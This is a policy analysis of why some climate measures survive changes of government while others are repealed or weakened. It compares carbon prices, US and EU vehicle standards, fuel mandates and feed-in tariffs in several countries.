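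Canada's industrial carbon price costs firms little because they pay only for emissions above a benchmark for their type of product. Suppose a steelworks emits one million tonnes and its benchmark, for the amount of steel it makes, is 900,000 tonnes. At C$80 a tonne, it owes C$8 million instead of the C$80 million it would owe under a simple tax. It still saves C$80 for every tonne it cuts, so it has the same incentive to cut as under the simple tax. A firm that gets below its benchmark earns credits it can sell to others, and would lose money if the system ended.

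Logg-Scarvell reports that many large companies came to accept Canada's industrial carbon price, and some argued for the certainty it gave them. Few voters had heard of it. She thinks that separating it from the consumer price kept the country's powerful fossil fuel industry out of the emotional campaign over household costs.

The industrial price has still weakened in some provinces. Saskatchewan stopped charging its version on the day the consumer charge ended, and Alberta froze its price at C$95 a tonne in May 2025. Poilievre promised to abolish the federal requirement too, but he lost the election, so the industrial price has not yet been through a change of government.

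### Australia

Australia repealed its carbon price, although it looks like the kind that should have lasted. Julia Gillard's minority Labor government legislated it in November 2011 with support from the Greens, and it began on 1 July 2012. It covered about 350 of the country's largest emitters and about 60% of national emissions. *The Effect of Pricing Instruments on CO2 Emissions* (Kraynak, Timilsina and Alberini, 2024) describes a fixed price of A$23 to A$25 a tonne, to be followed by a floating price linked to the European market. Jenny Macklin, the families minister, stressed that households would not pay it on motor fuel.

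Australian households paid the carbon tax through electricity prices. In estimates collected by Kraynak and colleagues, 67% to 150% of the carbon cost reached wholesale power prices. The Australian Treasury's *Household Assistance to Flow Under Clean Energy Legislation* (2011) forecast that the tax would cost households an average of A$9.90 a week, and that they would receive an average of A$10.10 a week through tax cuts and higher pensions and benefits. Nine in ten households would receive some assistance. The package came to A$14.3 billion over four years, according to the Australian Government's *Helping households* (2012).

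A tax cut is not obviously a carbon rebate, and Logg-Scarvell blames the government for failing to connect the two. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, had a simpler message. Because Gillard had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under her government, he could attack the policy as both a broken promise and a cost. He claimed it would wipe the steelmaking town of Whyalla off the map, and his ally Barnaby Joyce warned that a leg of lamb would cost A$100. Mining and business lobbies also opposed the policy, although it gave exporters free permits. The protests peaked in August 2011, almost a year before the carbon price took effect.

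Abbott's conservative Coalition won the election in September 2013 but took another ten months to repeal the carbon price. The Senate rejected the first repeal bills on 20 March 2014, though some accounts, including Logg-Scarvell's, date the repeal to 2013. According to *Bills Digest no. 3 2014–15* (St John and Swoboda 2014), the Coalition had 33 seats in the new Senate that sat from July and needed 39 votes. Labor and the Greens opposed repeal, so the Coalition needed six of the eight remaining senators, three of whom belonged to mining magnate Clive Palmer's party.

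Palmer agreed to abolish the carbon price if power companies had to pass the savings on to customers. InDaily's *Carbon tax abolished by Parliament* (2014) reports that the government was defeated again over his amendments before the Senate voted 39 to 32 for repeal. The Parliament of Australia's *Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Bill 2014* (2014) records the final vote and the assent on 17 July 2014.

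Palmer refused to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that lends to low-emission projects at a profit, and it survived the same Senate that ended the carbon price. The government's repeal package also left the first round of compensatory tax cuts in place and proposed to cancel only a second round, due in 2015. Repeal therefore let voters avoid the cost of the carbon price and keep most of the compensation, which made the policy much harder to defend.

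### France and Europe's second market

In France, the protests against fuel taxes grew out of petitions and social media, mostly outside parties and unions, and no party leader was at their centre. The carbon part of these taxes rose from €7 a tonne in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018, with €55 due in January 2019. In November 2018, hundreds of thousands of people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts. The government cancelled the January rise within weeks, and the rate stayed frozen for years. That weakened the tax, because the planned increases were meant to deliver most of its emissions cuts. Most of the revenue went into the general budget, and few motorists could have named anything they got in return.

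Other European governments remember those protests. In 2023 the EU adopted a second emissions market for buildings and road fuel, alongside its existing one for industry. Fuel suppliers will have to buy permits and will pass the cost on to drivers and households with gas boilers. The law set the start for 2027, allowed a one-year postponement if energy prices were very high, and created a fund of up to €65 billion for vulnerable households. In late 2025, after several member states had pressed for a delay, governments and the European Parliament agreed to start in 2028 instead.

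### Washington State changed its mind

Washington State offers the closest thing to a repeated test, because its voters have decided on carbon pricing three times. In 2016, about 59% voted against a carbon tax that would have risen to $25 a tonne and returned the money mainly through a lower sales tax. Some environmental groups declined to support it because it raised no money for clean energy. In 2018, about 57% voted against a $15 fee that would have funded clean energy and affected communities. Oil companies spent about $31 million opposing it.

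The legislature then passed a cap-and-trade law in 2021 without a referendum. Since 2023, the law has made large emitters and fuel suppliers buy permits at auction. Petrol prices rose, and opponents gathered enough signatures to put repeal on the November 2024 ballot. About 62% voted to keep the law.

Washington drivers were paying for the carbon price when they voted in 2024. Permits at about $30 would add roughly 27 cents to a gallon of gas, using Jenkins's conversion of nine cents for every $10. But voters in 2016 and 2018 were asked to accept a new cost in exchange for promises. By 2024 the revenue was already funding services such as free public transport for under-18s, and the ballot text stated that repeal would reduce funding for transport and clean air. Low- and middle-income households had also received a $200 credit on their electricity bills that September.

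Campaign money may explain part of the swing, since the defenders heavily outspent the repeal side in 2024 and the oil industry largely stayed out. The repeal effort did some damage even though it failed. Permit prices fell from about $52 in December 2023 to about $26 in March 2024, after the repeal measure had qualified for the ballot. This was presumably in part because firms saw less reason to buy permits that might soon be worthless.

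### The survivors

Sweden has kept a carbon tax on motorists since 1991, and the rate now exceeds SEK 1,300 (over €110) a tonne. For most of the tax's history, industry paid a reduced rate while motorists paid in full, the reverse of the arrangement Canada ended up with. *Sequencing, spending, and symbolism* (Lilliestam, Eckardt and Bersalli, 2025) explains that Sweden adopted the tax mainly as part of an income tax reform. The government also halved an older energy tax on fuels at the same time. Removing the carbon tax would mean finding the revenue elsewhere, so even a government with no interest in the climate would have a reason to keep it. When petrol and diesel prices spiked in 2022, Sweden cut the separate energy tax on those fuels.

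The EU's industrial emissions market has operated since 2005 and covers power stations, heavy industry and some aviation. Governments issued too many permits, many of them free, and the price fell below €5 a tonne in 2013. Later reforms withdrew the surplus permits, and the price briefly passed €100 in 2023. The weak start left a working system that later politicians could tighten, but it also meant nearly a decade with little pressure on emissions.

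Many surviving carbon taxes have a main purpose other than cutting emissions. Lilliestam and colleagues examined all 19 national carbon taxes that began below US$25 a tonne in rich countries, or US$10 in poorer ones, which is too low to have much effect. In 13 of the 19, the main purpose in the first five years was to raise money or meet international expectations. Chile used its tax to fund education and health, and Iceland introduced one to support its budget after the 2008 financial crisis, then made it permanent. Twelve of the 19 were still below these starting thresholds in 2023.

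Only three of these countries, Switzerland, France and Canada, started with a low tax and a plan to raise it quickly. France has since frozen its tax, and Canada has abolished the consumer part. Switzerland has kept its tax, which rises automatically when emissions fall too slowly. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the planned increases are the politically risky part, since each one gives opponents a date to campaign against. Such increases can still succeed, as in Ireland, which skipped planned increases after 2012 but in 2020 adopted a fixed yearly rise that took its tax past the threshold.

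The study can't show that low taxes survive and high ones don't, because it includes only taxes that still existed in 2022. It therefore leaves out Australia's carbon price, which was repealed in 2014, and any low tax that a government had abolished by then.

### Do prices on firms last longer?

Catherine Wolfram, an economist at MIT, argued in Heatmap that Canada's experience shows governments should price industrial emissions first and leave petrol alone until people have alternatives. Firms pay the tax to the government in all these cases, so a test of her idea should compare carbon prices by whether they appear in the price of petrol.

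| Carbon price | Raises pump prices? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2012 | Not for households | Repealed in 2014 |
| Canada, industrial | Barely | Kept, but weaker in two provinces |
| EU, industrial market | No | Kept, after years of very low prices |
| Canada, fuel charge | Yes | Set to zero in 2025 |
| France | Yes | Frozen since 2018 |
| EU, second market | Yes, once it starts | Delayed to 2028 |
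| Washington State | Yes | Kept by referendum in 2024 |
| Sweden | Yes | Kept since 1991 |

The pattern weakly supports Wolfram's argument, though it rests on only eight well-known cases. Three of the five carbon prices that drivers pay at the pump have been removed, frozen or delayed, while one of the other three has been repealed. That one was Australia's, which started with industry and spared motorists but was still repealed after the first change of government. Power bills drove opposition there, as pump prices did in Canada.

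The losses people would face from repeal seem to matter at least as much. Repeal would open a gap in Sweden's budget, and in Washington it would have ended services that people were using. In Australia voters kept most of their compensation after repeal, and many Canadians didn't know they were receiving any. This reading also explains why Canadian firms, which hold credits and have invested based on the carbon price, defended it better than households did.

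Party competition is the main rival explanation. In Australia and Canada, a major party made abolishing the carbon price its central promise for years, while no comparable campaign took hold in Sweden. Party competition probably contributed to the repeals, but it can't be treated as a separate cause, because parties choose to campaign against taxes that look easy to attack.

### What happened to emissions afterwards

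Australia has the longest record after a repeal. O'Gorman and Jotzo's *Impact of the Carbon Price on Australia's Electricity Demand, Supply and Emissions* (2014) found that emissions from the main electricity grid were 8.2% lower during the two years of the price than in the two years before. Demand fell by 3.8% and emissions per unit of electricity by 4.6%. According to The Conversation's *One year on from the carbon price experiment*, emissions per unit fell for most of the two years but rose consistently after June 2014. RenewEconomy's *Australia's electricity emissions jump 5.5% since Coalition dumps carbon price* (2016) reports that total grid emissions in the year to March 2016 were 5.5% higher than in the last year of the price.

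Before-and-after comparisons like these can't separate the effect of the carbon price from other changes at the time. Kraynak and colleagues tried to isolate it by building a "synthetic Australia", a weighted mix of economies without national carbon prices whose emissions per person had moved like Australia's before 2009. The mix is mostly Taiwan, Israel (with Gaza and the West Bank) and Canada. Australia's actual emissions from 2009 to 2018 averaged about 7% below those of the mix. The gap widened from 2011 to 2014, then stopped growing in 2015, immediately after the repeal.

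The gap did not close again, so some of the benefit outlasted the policy. Wind and solar farms built in those years kept running. The rise in grid emissions is consistent with this because the 7% refers to emissions per person across all sectors, and Australia's population was growing. The estimate combines the effects of the carbon price and a large increase in the national renewable energy target, which parliament lowered in 2015, so the price's share of the 7% is unknown. The estimate is also only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

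For Canada there are only forecasts so far, because the national inventory for 2025 is not due until 2027. The government forecast that the fuel charge would cut emissions by almost 13 million tonnes in 2030 in the provinces it covered, or about 2% of the national total. This assumed a charge of C$170 a tonne, more than double the highest rate Canadian drivers ever paid.

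## Why do vehicle and fuel standards draw less backlash than carbon taxes, and how are they undone?

Congress last raised the US federal petrol tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon. Since then, Republican and Democratic administrations have both raised the fuel economy standards that make carmakers sell more efficient vehicles, without provoking anything like the French yellow vest protests. Standards draw less backlash mainly because the people who pay for them can't see the cost. That also makes them easy to weaken, because few voters notice when a standard stops working. By September 2026 the US standards no longer carried fines and were nearly a third less stringent, although the 1975 statute behind them was still in force.

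### How a fleet average works

A fuel economy standard applies to the average across all the vehicles a manufacturer sells in a year, so a company may sell an inefficient pickup if it sells enough efficient models to offset it. The US programme, Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE), gives each model a target based on its size, so a firm that sells mostly large vehicles has to meet a lower average fuel economy.

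The average counts fuel burned per mile:

average = vehicles sold ÷ (sum over models of vehicles sold ÷ miles per gallon)

Suppose a company sells 100,000 cars that each get 30 miles per gallon (mpg), then replaces 10,000 of them with electric cars. Consumer Reports' *NHTSA Checks the Box on Its Legal Requirement to Set CAFE Standards* estimates that an electric car would count as roughly 300 to 400 mpg in 2027. At 350 mpg, the company's average rises to 100,000 ÷ (90,000/30 + 10,000/350), or 33 mpg.

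If the standard is 33 mpg, those electric cars save the company from a fine. At the 2024 rate of $17 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon, a shortfall of 3 mpg would cost $510 a vehicle, or $51 million for the whole fleet, so each of the 10,000 electric cars saves the company $5,100. The company could instead buy credits from a rival that beat its own standard, but it wouldn't pay more for them than the fine. The fine therefore caps both the price of credits and the cost of complying, and if it falls to zero, credits lose their value too. Manufacturers paid more than $1.1 billion in fines for model years 2011 to 2020, according to Sidley.

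### Where the cost goes

Carmakers spread the cost of better engines, or of discounts on efficient models, across the prices of their whole range, so buyers don't see it as a separate item on the invoice. At first only people who buy new cars pay, once every several years, and they get lower fuel bills in return. The Trump administration estimated that its loosening of the standards in 2026 would cut $1,300 from the average price of a new vehicle, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). That is under 3% of the price of a $50,000 car, roughly what a new one costs, and a buyer could easily mistake it for part of the dealer's margin.

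Economists have long complained that standards are an expensive way to save fuel. *Should a vehicle fuel economy standard be combined with an economy-wide greenhouse gas emissions constraint?* (Karplus, Paltsev and colleagues, 2013) used a model of the US economy to compare a standard with a fuel tax that saved the same amount of petrol. The standard cost at least six to fourteen times as much. Each gallon releases the same amount of carbon dioxide, so the ratio is the same per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided.

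A fuel tax immediately gives every driver a reason to drive less, including those with old cars. A standard changes only new cars, so it takes more than a decade to work through the fleet. It also makes those new cars cheaper to drive per mile, which encourages people to drive more, and it gives some owners a reason to keep an old car longer.

The estimate assumes that car buyers weigh future fuel savings sensibly. If they mostly ignore those savings, a standard can save them money, and NHTSA, the road safety agency that sets the standards, said its 2022 rule would do so. The 2026 rollback gives a rough check. The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the rollback, cites the agency's analysis as showing that Americans would spend an average of $1,600 more on fuel, compared with the $1,300 saved on the car. The comparison depends on future petrol prices and on how heavily one discounts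 later savings, but the rollback appears to leave the average buyer worse off even on the government's figures.

The car price is easier to campaign on. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize "Freedom Means Affordable Cars" Initiative* presents the looser standards as relief for families and as the end of an illegal "EV mandate". This was an attempt to make a hidden cost visible, as Ontario's petrol pump stickers did for the carbon charge. That is harder to do for a car, because a sticker can't show how much of its price a regulation caused.

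### Fifty years of tightening and loosening

Congress created the CAFE standards in 1975, after an oil embargo, to reduce dependence on imported oil. The standard for cars rose from 18 mpg in 1978 to 27.5 mpg in 1985. According to EPA trend data, the average new vehicle's real-world fuel economy rose from 13.1 mpg in 1975 to 22 mpg in 1987. High oil prices explain part of that gain, but the standards were demanding, and carmakers redesigned most of their models.

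Then progress stopped. The Reagan administration lowered the car standard to 26 mpg for 1986, and after it returned to 27.5 mpg in 1990 it stayed there for two decades. From 1995 to 2001, Congress barred the Department of Transportation from spending money on any change. Buyers moved to sport utility vehicles, which the law treated as light trucks with a much weaker standard. By 2004 the average new vehicle had slipped to 19.3 mpg, even though the standards had never been repealed.

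A 2007 act signed by George W. Bush required at least 35 mpg by 2020, and in 2012 the Obama administration set a target of 54.5 mpg by 2025. These are laboratory figures, and cars do considerably worse on the road. Most large carmakers accepted the 2012 deal, partly because it gave them one national programme instead of separate rules from NHTSA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California.

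Each of the next three administrations changed course. Under Trump, a 2020 rule for model years 2021 to 2026 replaced the Obama standards (IEA, *The Safer Affordable Fuel Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Final Rule*) and cut the yearly increase to 1.5%. In 2022, Biden's NHTSA replaced that rule and set larger increases of 8% a year for 2024 and 2025 and 10% for 2026, which would have brought the average to about 49 mpg. In 2024, it added a target of 50.4 mpg for 2031, or about 38 mpg on the road by Consumer Reports' conversion.

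Carmakers need several years to design a new model, so by 2024 they had good reason to doubt that any given standard would still apply when the model went on sale.

### How the standards lost their force after 2025

The second Trump administration and its allies in Congress have gone much further, using several methods at once.

| Date | Step | Who took it | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
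| May–June 2025 | Revoked the waivers behind California's stricter vehicle rules | Congress and the president | An act of Congress or a court ruling |
| June 2025 | Announced limited enforcement of existing fuel economy standards | NHTSA | A new policy from the agency |
| July 2025 | Cut the maximum fine to $0 | Congress and the president | An act of Congress |
| February 2026 | Repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles | EPA | A court ruling, or possibly an act of Congress |
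| September 2026 | Cut the 2031 fuel economy target from 50.4 to 34.9 mpg | NHTSA | A new rule, with 18 months' notice for any tightening |

The fine for missing fuel-economy standards had been losing value to inflation for decades. It started at $5 per tenth of a mile per gallon in 1975, about $29 in 2024 prices, so even the later $17 rate was a cut in real terms. The first Trump administration tried to block an increase required by the law on inflation adjustments. A federal appeals court struck down its rule in August 2020 because regulators had missed the short window for reconsidering the amount, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP).

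Congress faced no such limit when it abolished the fine in July 2025. It probably left the rest of the programme alone because of Senate procedure. A budget bill can pass with a simple majority if its provisions concern money, as a fine does, but an ordinary bill to repeal the programme would have needed 60 votes, and Republicans had 53.

The relief was also retroactive. Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA told carmakers they would owe no fines for missing the standards as far back as model year 2022. Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, had paid $190.7 million in fines the year before. Companies that had spent money to comply or buy credits got nothing back.

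The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards than the federal government if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may copy them. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew California's 2013 waiver, and the EPA and NHTSA also argued that federal law overrode such state rules. Biden's EPA restored the waiver in 2022. In 2025 Congress revoked newer waivers under the Congressional Review Act, which also bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation, so a later president could not restore these waivers as easily as Biden restored the earlier one. California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the measures.

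**The endangerment finding.** Since 2010, the EPA had also limited vehicles' greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. Its authority came from *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision which held that these gases are air pollutants under the act (Vergano, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over scrapping the 'endangerment finding'*). In 2009 the EPA formally found that these gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate them.

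EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the finding and every vehicle standard that rested on it, back to model year 2012. The agency argued that Congress never gave it power to regulate vehicles over global climate change, and that removing all emissions from American vehicles would barely affect global temperatures. It had also considered disputing the climate science, but the final rule does not rely on that. The argument about global temperatures would defeat almost any national policy on a global risk.

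The next administrator could have reversed a repeal based only on a different scientific judgement, but if the courts accept that the EPA lacks the power to set these standards, only Congress can restore it. A ruling against the EPA, however, would revive the finding and with it the duty to regulate. Health and environmental groups and 18 young people filed petitions against the repeal on 18 February 2026. Harvard EELP also lists a petition filed two days later by the Zero Emission Transportation Association, an electric vehicle trade group. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) reports that no court had issued a final decision by 8 December.

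In September 2026, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) weakened fuel-efficiency standards for model years 2022 to 2031. Many of those vehicles were already on the road, so the rule will mostly affect models from 2028 on. Petrol cost close to $4.50 a gallon on the day of the announcement, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). High fuel prices had turned Canadians against their carbon charge, but they did not stop the US government from weakening a policy that saves fuel.

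On 2 October, environmental and consumer groups sued the Trump administration over its fuel economy rollback. Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule will raise fuel consumption by more than 121 billion gallons through 2050. Burning that much petrol would release about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The groups also argue that the 2031 fleet could be less efficient than the 2024 one. Roll Call reports a rise from 30.1 mpg in 2024, so the two sources are probably using different measures.

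Suing over what Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* calls "seemingly inconsequential standards with no penalties" can still make sense, because Congress could bring the fines back in a single budget bill, and they would then apply to whatever standard was on the books. Restoring the standard takes longer, because the law lets NHTSA loosen a standard at any time but requires 18 months' notice before the start of a model year to tighten one.

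### Corn growers against pump prices

The United States also has standards for fuel, and two of them have had very different politics. The federal Renewable Fuel Standard, which dates from 2005, makes refiners and importers blend set amounts of biofuel into petrol and diesel or buy credits from firms that do. California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, in force since 2011, sets a falling limit on emissions per unit of energy across all transport fuels, counting emissions from production as well as burning. Suppliers that miss the limit buy credits from sellers of cleaner fuels. Under both standards, suppliers pass much of the cost on to drivers.

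The federal standard has strong defenders because it guarantees a market for corn, the source of most American ethanol. When Trump's EPA considered cutting the required volumes in 2017, senators from Iowa and other farm states threatened to hold up his nominees, and the agency backed down within weeks. In 2019 it exempted 31 small refineries, and after farm groups protested, the administration promised to make up the lost demand. In June 2025 the EPA proposed record volumes for the next two years, a month before it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding.

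The Renewable Fuel Standard has lasted best where it had defenders from the start. The corn ethanol requirement has survived every change of party since 2005, though its climate benefit is more doubtful than that of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from grasses, wood and crop waste. Congress ordered 16 billion gallons of cellulosic biofuel for 2022, but hardly anyone was producing it, and the EPA cut the requirement to about 0.6 billion gallons. An industry of any size would have fought to keep the target, despite the shortage.

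California's programme pays a scattered group of beneficiaries, including renewable diesel producers, dairy farms that capture methane and electric vehicle chargers. Many of the fuels come from other states. In September 2023 the state's own regulator, the California Air Resources Board, published an estimate that tighter limits could add 47 cents to a gallon of petrol in 2025. Canada's carbon charge added about the same amount at its peak, after converting units and currencies. The board later said the figure was not a forecast, but Republicans campaigned on it.

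The board tightened the standard anyway in November 2024, from a 20% cut by 2030 to a 30% cut. A state office sent the rule back for unclear drafting, and it took effect in July 2025 after corrections. A Republican bill to cancel it failed. Democrats have controlled California's government for as long as the programme has operated, so it has never faced a hostile government. The federal standard has survived hostile governments several times.

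### When a mandate's cost becomes visible

Milan's car ban showed that a rule can anger the people it singles out. Germany's 2023 heating law and the European Union's 2035 rule for new cars angered people on a much larger scale, and governments softened both before most people had to comply.

In February 2023 a German newspaper leaked a draft law that would have required almost every heating system installed from January 2024 to use at least 65% renewable energy. For many homeowners that meant a heat pump, and installing one could cost tens of thousands of euros. The tabloid *Bild* called the proposal the "heating hammer". The government had not yet made a firm promise of compensation, and the governing parties then argued over the draft in public for months.

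Parliament passed a much weaker law in September. From January 2024, the requirement applied only to new buildings in new development areas. It would apply to existing homes only after towns had drawn up heating plans, due by mid-2026 in cities of more than 100,000 people and by mid-2028 elsewhere. The government also offered to pay up to 70% of the first €30,000 in costs for a single home, or as much as €21,000.

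These changes came too late to prevent the governing parties' losses in Bavaria and Hesse in October 2023. The rule had not yet taken effect and no household had received the new subsidy, so voters were reacting to what they expected to pay. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to abolish the law, and in February 2026 its parties agreed to drop the 65% requirement.

The EU's car rule is a fleet-average standard like the American one, measured in carbon dioxide per kilometre. The version adopted in 2023 requires a 100% cut from 2021 levels by 2035. A carmaker's average can't reach zero while it still sells petrol cars, so the standard then becomes a ban, and most people call it one. In the four-country survey of climate measures, such a ban was less popular than a carbon tax.

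The EU weakened its car CO2 targets in stages. In 2025 it let carmakers meet that year's target as an average over three years. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a 90% cut for 2035. By October 2026 the three main centrist groups in the European Parliament had agreed on 87.5%, according to Padeanu's *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*. The Parliament's environment committee adopted that figure on 4 November by 48 votes to 30, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026).

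The committee would let carmakers use credits for low-carbon European steel to offset a further 7.5% of 2021 emissions. With an 87.5% cut from 2021 levels, a company could still sell one petrol car for every seven electric cars, if its petrol cars emitted as much as the average new car of 2021. The committee would also lower the 2030 target for vans from the 50% in current law to 35%. The text is softer than a Franco-German compromise reached three weeks earlier, according to *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035* (Leroy, 2026).

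The 100% target still stands, as EconoTimes' *EU Parliament Committee Backs 87.5% Car Emissions Target for 2035* (2026) notes, and Durán (2026), in *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita*, reports that Parliament planned a further vote in December. But the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, is already advertising the committee vote as keeping its pledge to reverse the ban. Politicians usually weaken American fuel economy rules through technical changes, but the cost of the EU target was visible enough that they could boast about weakening it.

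### Do standards last only where they demand little?

One could conclude from this history that a standard survives only while it requires little of anyone. CAFE's longest quiet period came while the car standard stayed at 27.5 mpg. Governments loosened the 2012 and 2022 increases, the German law and the EU ban, all of which required large changes. Even the corn ethanol requirement may require less than it seems to, since refiners would use a lot of ethanol anyway to raise octane.

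The pattern holds, but it has important exceptions. The first CAFE standards required fuel economy to rise by more than 50% in seven years, and the Reagan administration trimmed them by only 1.5 mpg. Limits on smog-forming pollutants are a stronger exception. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons within five years. Carmakers won several delays, and the full limits took effect only in the early 1980s. Administrations of both parties have tightened them since, and the EPA estimates that new cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1960s cars did. The February 2026 repeal removed only the greenhouse gas limits.

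Smog standards had advantages that carbon standards lack. People could see and smell the pollution in their own cities, and they benefited within years. The main remedy, the catalytic converter, raised the price of a car without changing how anyone drove or refuelled.

Timing also seems to matter, because firms that have already paid to comply have a reason to defend a rule. When the Reagan administration loosened CAFE at the request of Ford and General Motors, Chrysler objected because it had spent heavily to meet the original standard. In 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to keep improving their cars faster than Trump's planned rule required, while General Motors and Toyota backed the administration in court. The four that sided with California were defending investments they had already made and hedging against a stricter government later. By September 2026,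 the main carmakers' association was calling the new rollback an "appropriate course correction". The abandoned target was still five years away, so the association's members had probably not yet made most of the investments needed to meet it.

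## Did feed-in tariffs and green industrial policy create defenders strong enough to save them?

A subsidy should win defenders sooner than a fuel economy standard, because it pays recipients from the first day, whereas carmakers had to spend money to meet a standard before they had a reason to defend it. Most governments have kept paying the owners of existing solar panels and wind farms, but have cut the subsidy for newcomers or closed it to them. Spain also cut payments to existing plants. The US Congress passed the largest climate subsidy in the country's history in 2022 and ended much of it three years later, although most of the investment had gone to districts held by the party that voted to end it.

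### How a subsidy is supposed to protect itself

In 2015 Jonas Meckling of the University of California, Berkeley, and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that governments should subsidise clean industries first and penalise polluters later, a sequence that Berkeley News' *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015) summarises as "carrots buy sticks". A subsidy makes it profitable to build solar farms, so firms enter the business, hire people and borrow money. Those firms, their workers and their lenders would lose if the subsidy ended, so they have a reason to lobby for it and for climate policy in general. Meckling and his colleagues accept that subsidies may cut emissions less efficiently than a carbon price, but argue that subsidies build political support for a price later.

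Their main statistical evidence is that, of the 54 countries, states and provinces that had a carbon price by 2013, about two-thirds had first adopted a feed-in tariff or a renewable quota, according to E&E News' *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*. This fits the theory but can't establish it. Places with green-minded voters would probably adopt both policies anyway, and many American states adopted renewable quotas but never went on to price carbon.

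A feed-in tariff also creates people who pay for it, and its cost grows as each year's contracts add to the earlier ones. Suppose each year's new solar panels come with 20-year contracts worth €1 billion a year. After ten years the annual bill is €10 billion. If the government then cuts the rate for new contracts by a quarter, it saves only €250 million in the next year, because the old contracts continue. A government that wants a large saving quickly has to break promises it has already made.

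### Germany and Britain

Germany and Britain ran similar feed-in tariffs. Under a 2000 law, Germany paid owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, and the rate for new installations fell each year. Britain's tariff began in 2010 at 41.3 pence per kilowatt-hour for 25 years. Electricity customers in both countries funded the payments through their bills. The price of panels then fell faster than the tariffs did, so returns rose and people rushed to install them.

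By 2012, solar support cost German consumers more than €7 billion a year, or nearly €90 per person. Britain's solar support cost about £1 billion a year by 2015, or roughly £15 per person, but Britain, not Germany, retreated from its policy.

In 2011 the British Treasury capped the total that green policies could add to energy bills. In the summer of 2015 officials forecast that spending would exceed the cap, and its rules required the energy department to cut costs at once. The Conservatives, who had just won a majority, reduced solar tariffs by 64–85% in early 2016 and closed the scheme to new applicants in April 2019. The solar industry warned of bankruptcies and job losses, but it employed only about 10,000 people, and ministers largely ignored it.

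Close to a million British households had solar panels on the feed-in tariff scheme by the time it ended. They seem to be the kind of constituency the theory predicts, but they hardly fought the cuts because the government kept paying them. The cuts fell on people who had not yet applied, most of whom did not know they would have wanted to apply.

The German defenders were better organised. Households, farmers, cooperatives and town-owned utilities had bought panels, and by 2011 the solar industry employed more than 110,000 people, many of them in factories in the former East Germany. When Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition proposed deep tariff cuts in 2012, the Bundesrat, the upper house where the German states vote, blocked the bill. Merkel's own party led some of the states that opposed it.

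The defenders won only a compromise. The law that passed in June cut tariffs for new installations by 20–29% and limited the solar capacity that could receive support to 52 gigawatts. The factories didn't last. Chinese competitors undercut them, and by 2013–14 employment in the industry had fallen back to its 2007 level. Factory jobs may have helped the tariff in 2012, but they can't explain why German support for solar continued after most of those jobs had gone.

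Campos and colleagues explain the difference between the two countries mainly by their institutions. Germany's proportional representation spreads blame for high bills across coalition partners, whereas in Britain a single governing party takes all of it. Germany also exempted energy-intensive firms from the surcharge in 2003 and later widened the exemption, which raised household bills but removed the opponents with the most reason to organise. Germany's more equal incomes helped too. In 2010 it spent about four times as large a share of its national income on renewable support as Britain did, but the cost took only about twice as large a share of the poorest households' income. Because the two countries differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much each factor mattered.

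### Did the German constitution protect the tariff?

Campos and colleagues also write that "constitutional entrenchment" of the tariffs, with a supermajority needed to amend them, sustained German investment for two decades. This overstates the protection, because the German parliament has amended the tariff law every few years by ordinary majorities and cut the rates sharply in 2012.

The study behind the claim is May and Chiappinelli's *Too Good to Be True?* (2022), a game-theory model with a numerical comparison of Germany and Spain. In the slides for an earlier version, May and Chiappinelli (2019) say more narrowly that the German constitution backs payments already promised, so parliament can change them retrospectively only with a qualified majority. This gives strong protection to owners who have already installed panels but none to people planning to install them next year.

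A dispute in 2013 fits the narrower version. Two federal ministers proposed cutting payments to existing installations. The government dropped the idea within weeks, according to CleanTechnica's *No Retroactive Cuts To Germany's Solar Feed-in Tariffs* (2013). Hans-Josef Fell, a Green member of parliament who had helped write the original law, complained that the proposal alone had damaged investors' trust.

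The model gives another reason why Germany kept its promises. A wind farm costs a lot to build and very little to run, so once it exists, a government can pay less than it promised and the turbines will keep turning. Investors who expect this will build less. In the model, a government keeps its word if

value of emissions avoided through higher power prices + value of emissions avoided by future wind and solar farms ≥ what consumers would save if it paid less

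with each term added up over future years, and later years counting for less. Keeping the promise therefore pays better for a government that is patient, and for one whose fossil fuel plants are dirty, since each new wind farm then avoids more pollution.

Germany and Spain had similar costs when Spain broke its promises, at about €37 and €34 per megawatt-hour of electricity demand. May and Chiappinelli attribute the different outcomes to Germany's dirtier power plants and greater patience. Spain's debt crisis presumably helps explain the difference in patience. Their model doesn't include lobbying by solar owners. So the German case fits the theory that subsidies create their own defenders, but it also fits a government that wanted investors to keep building.

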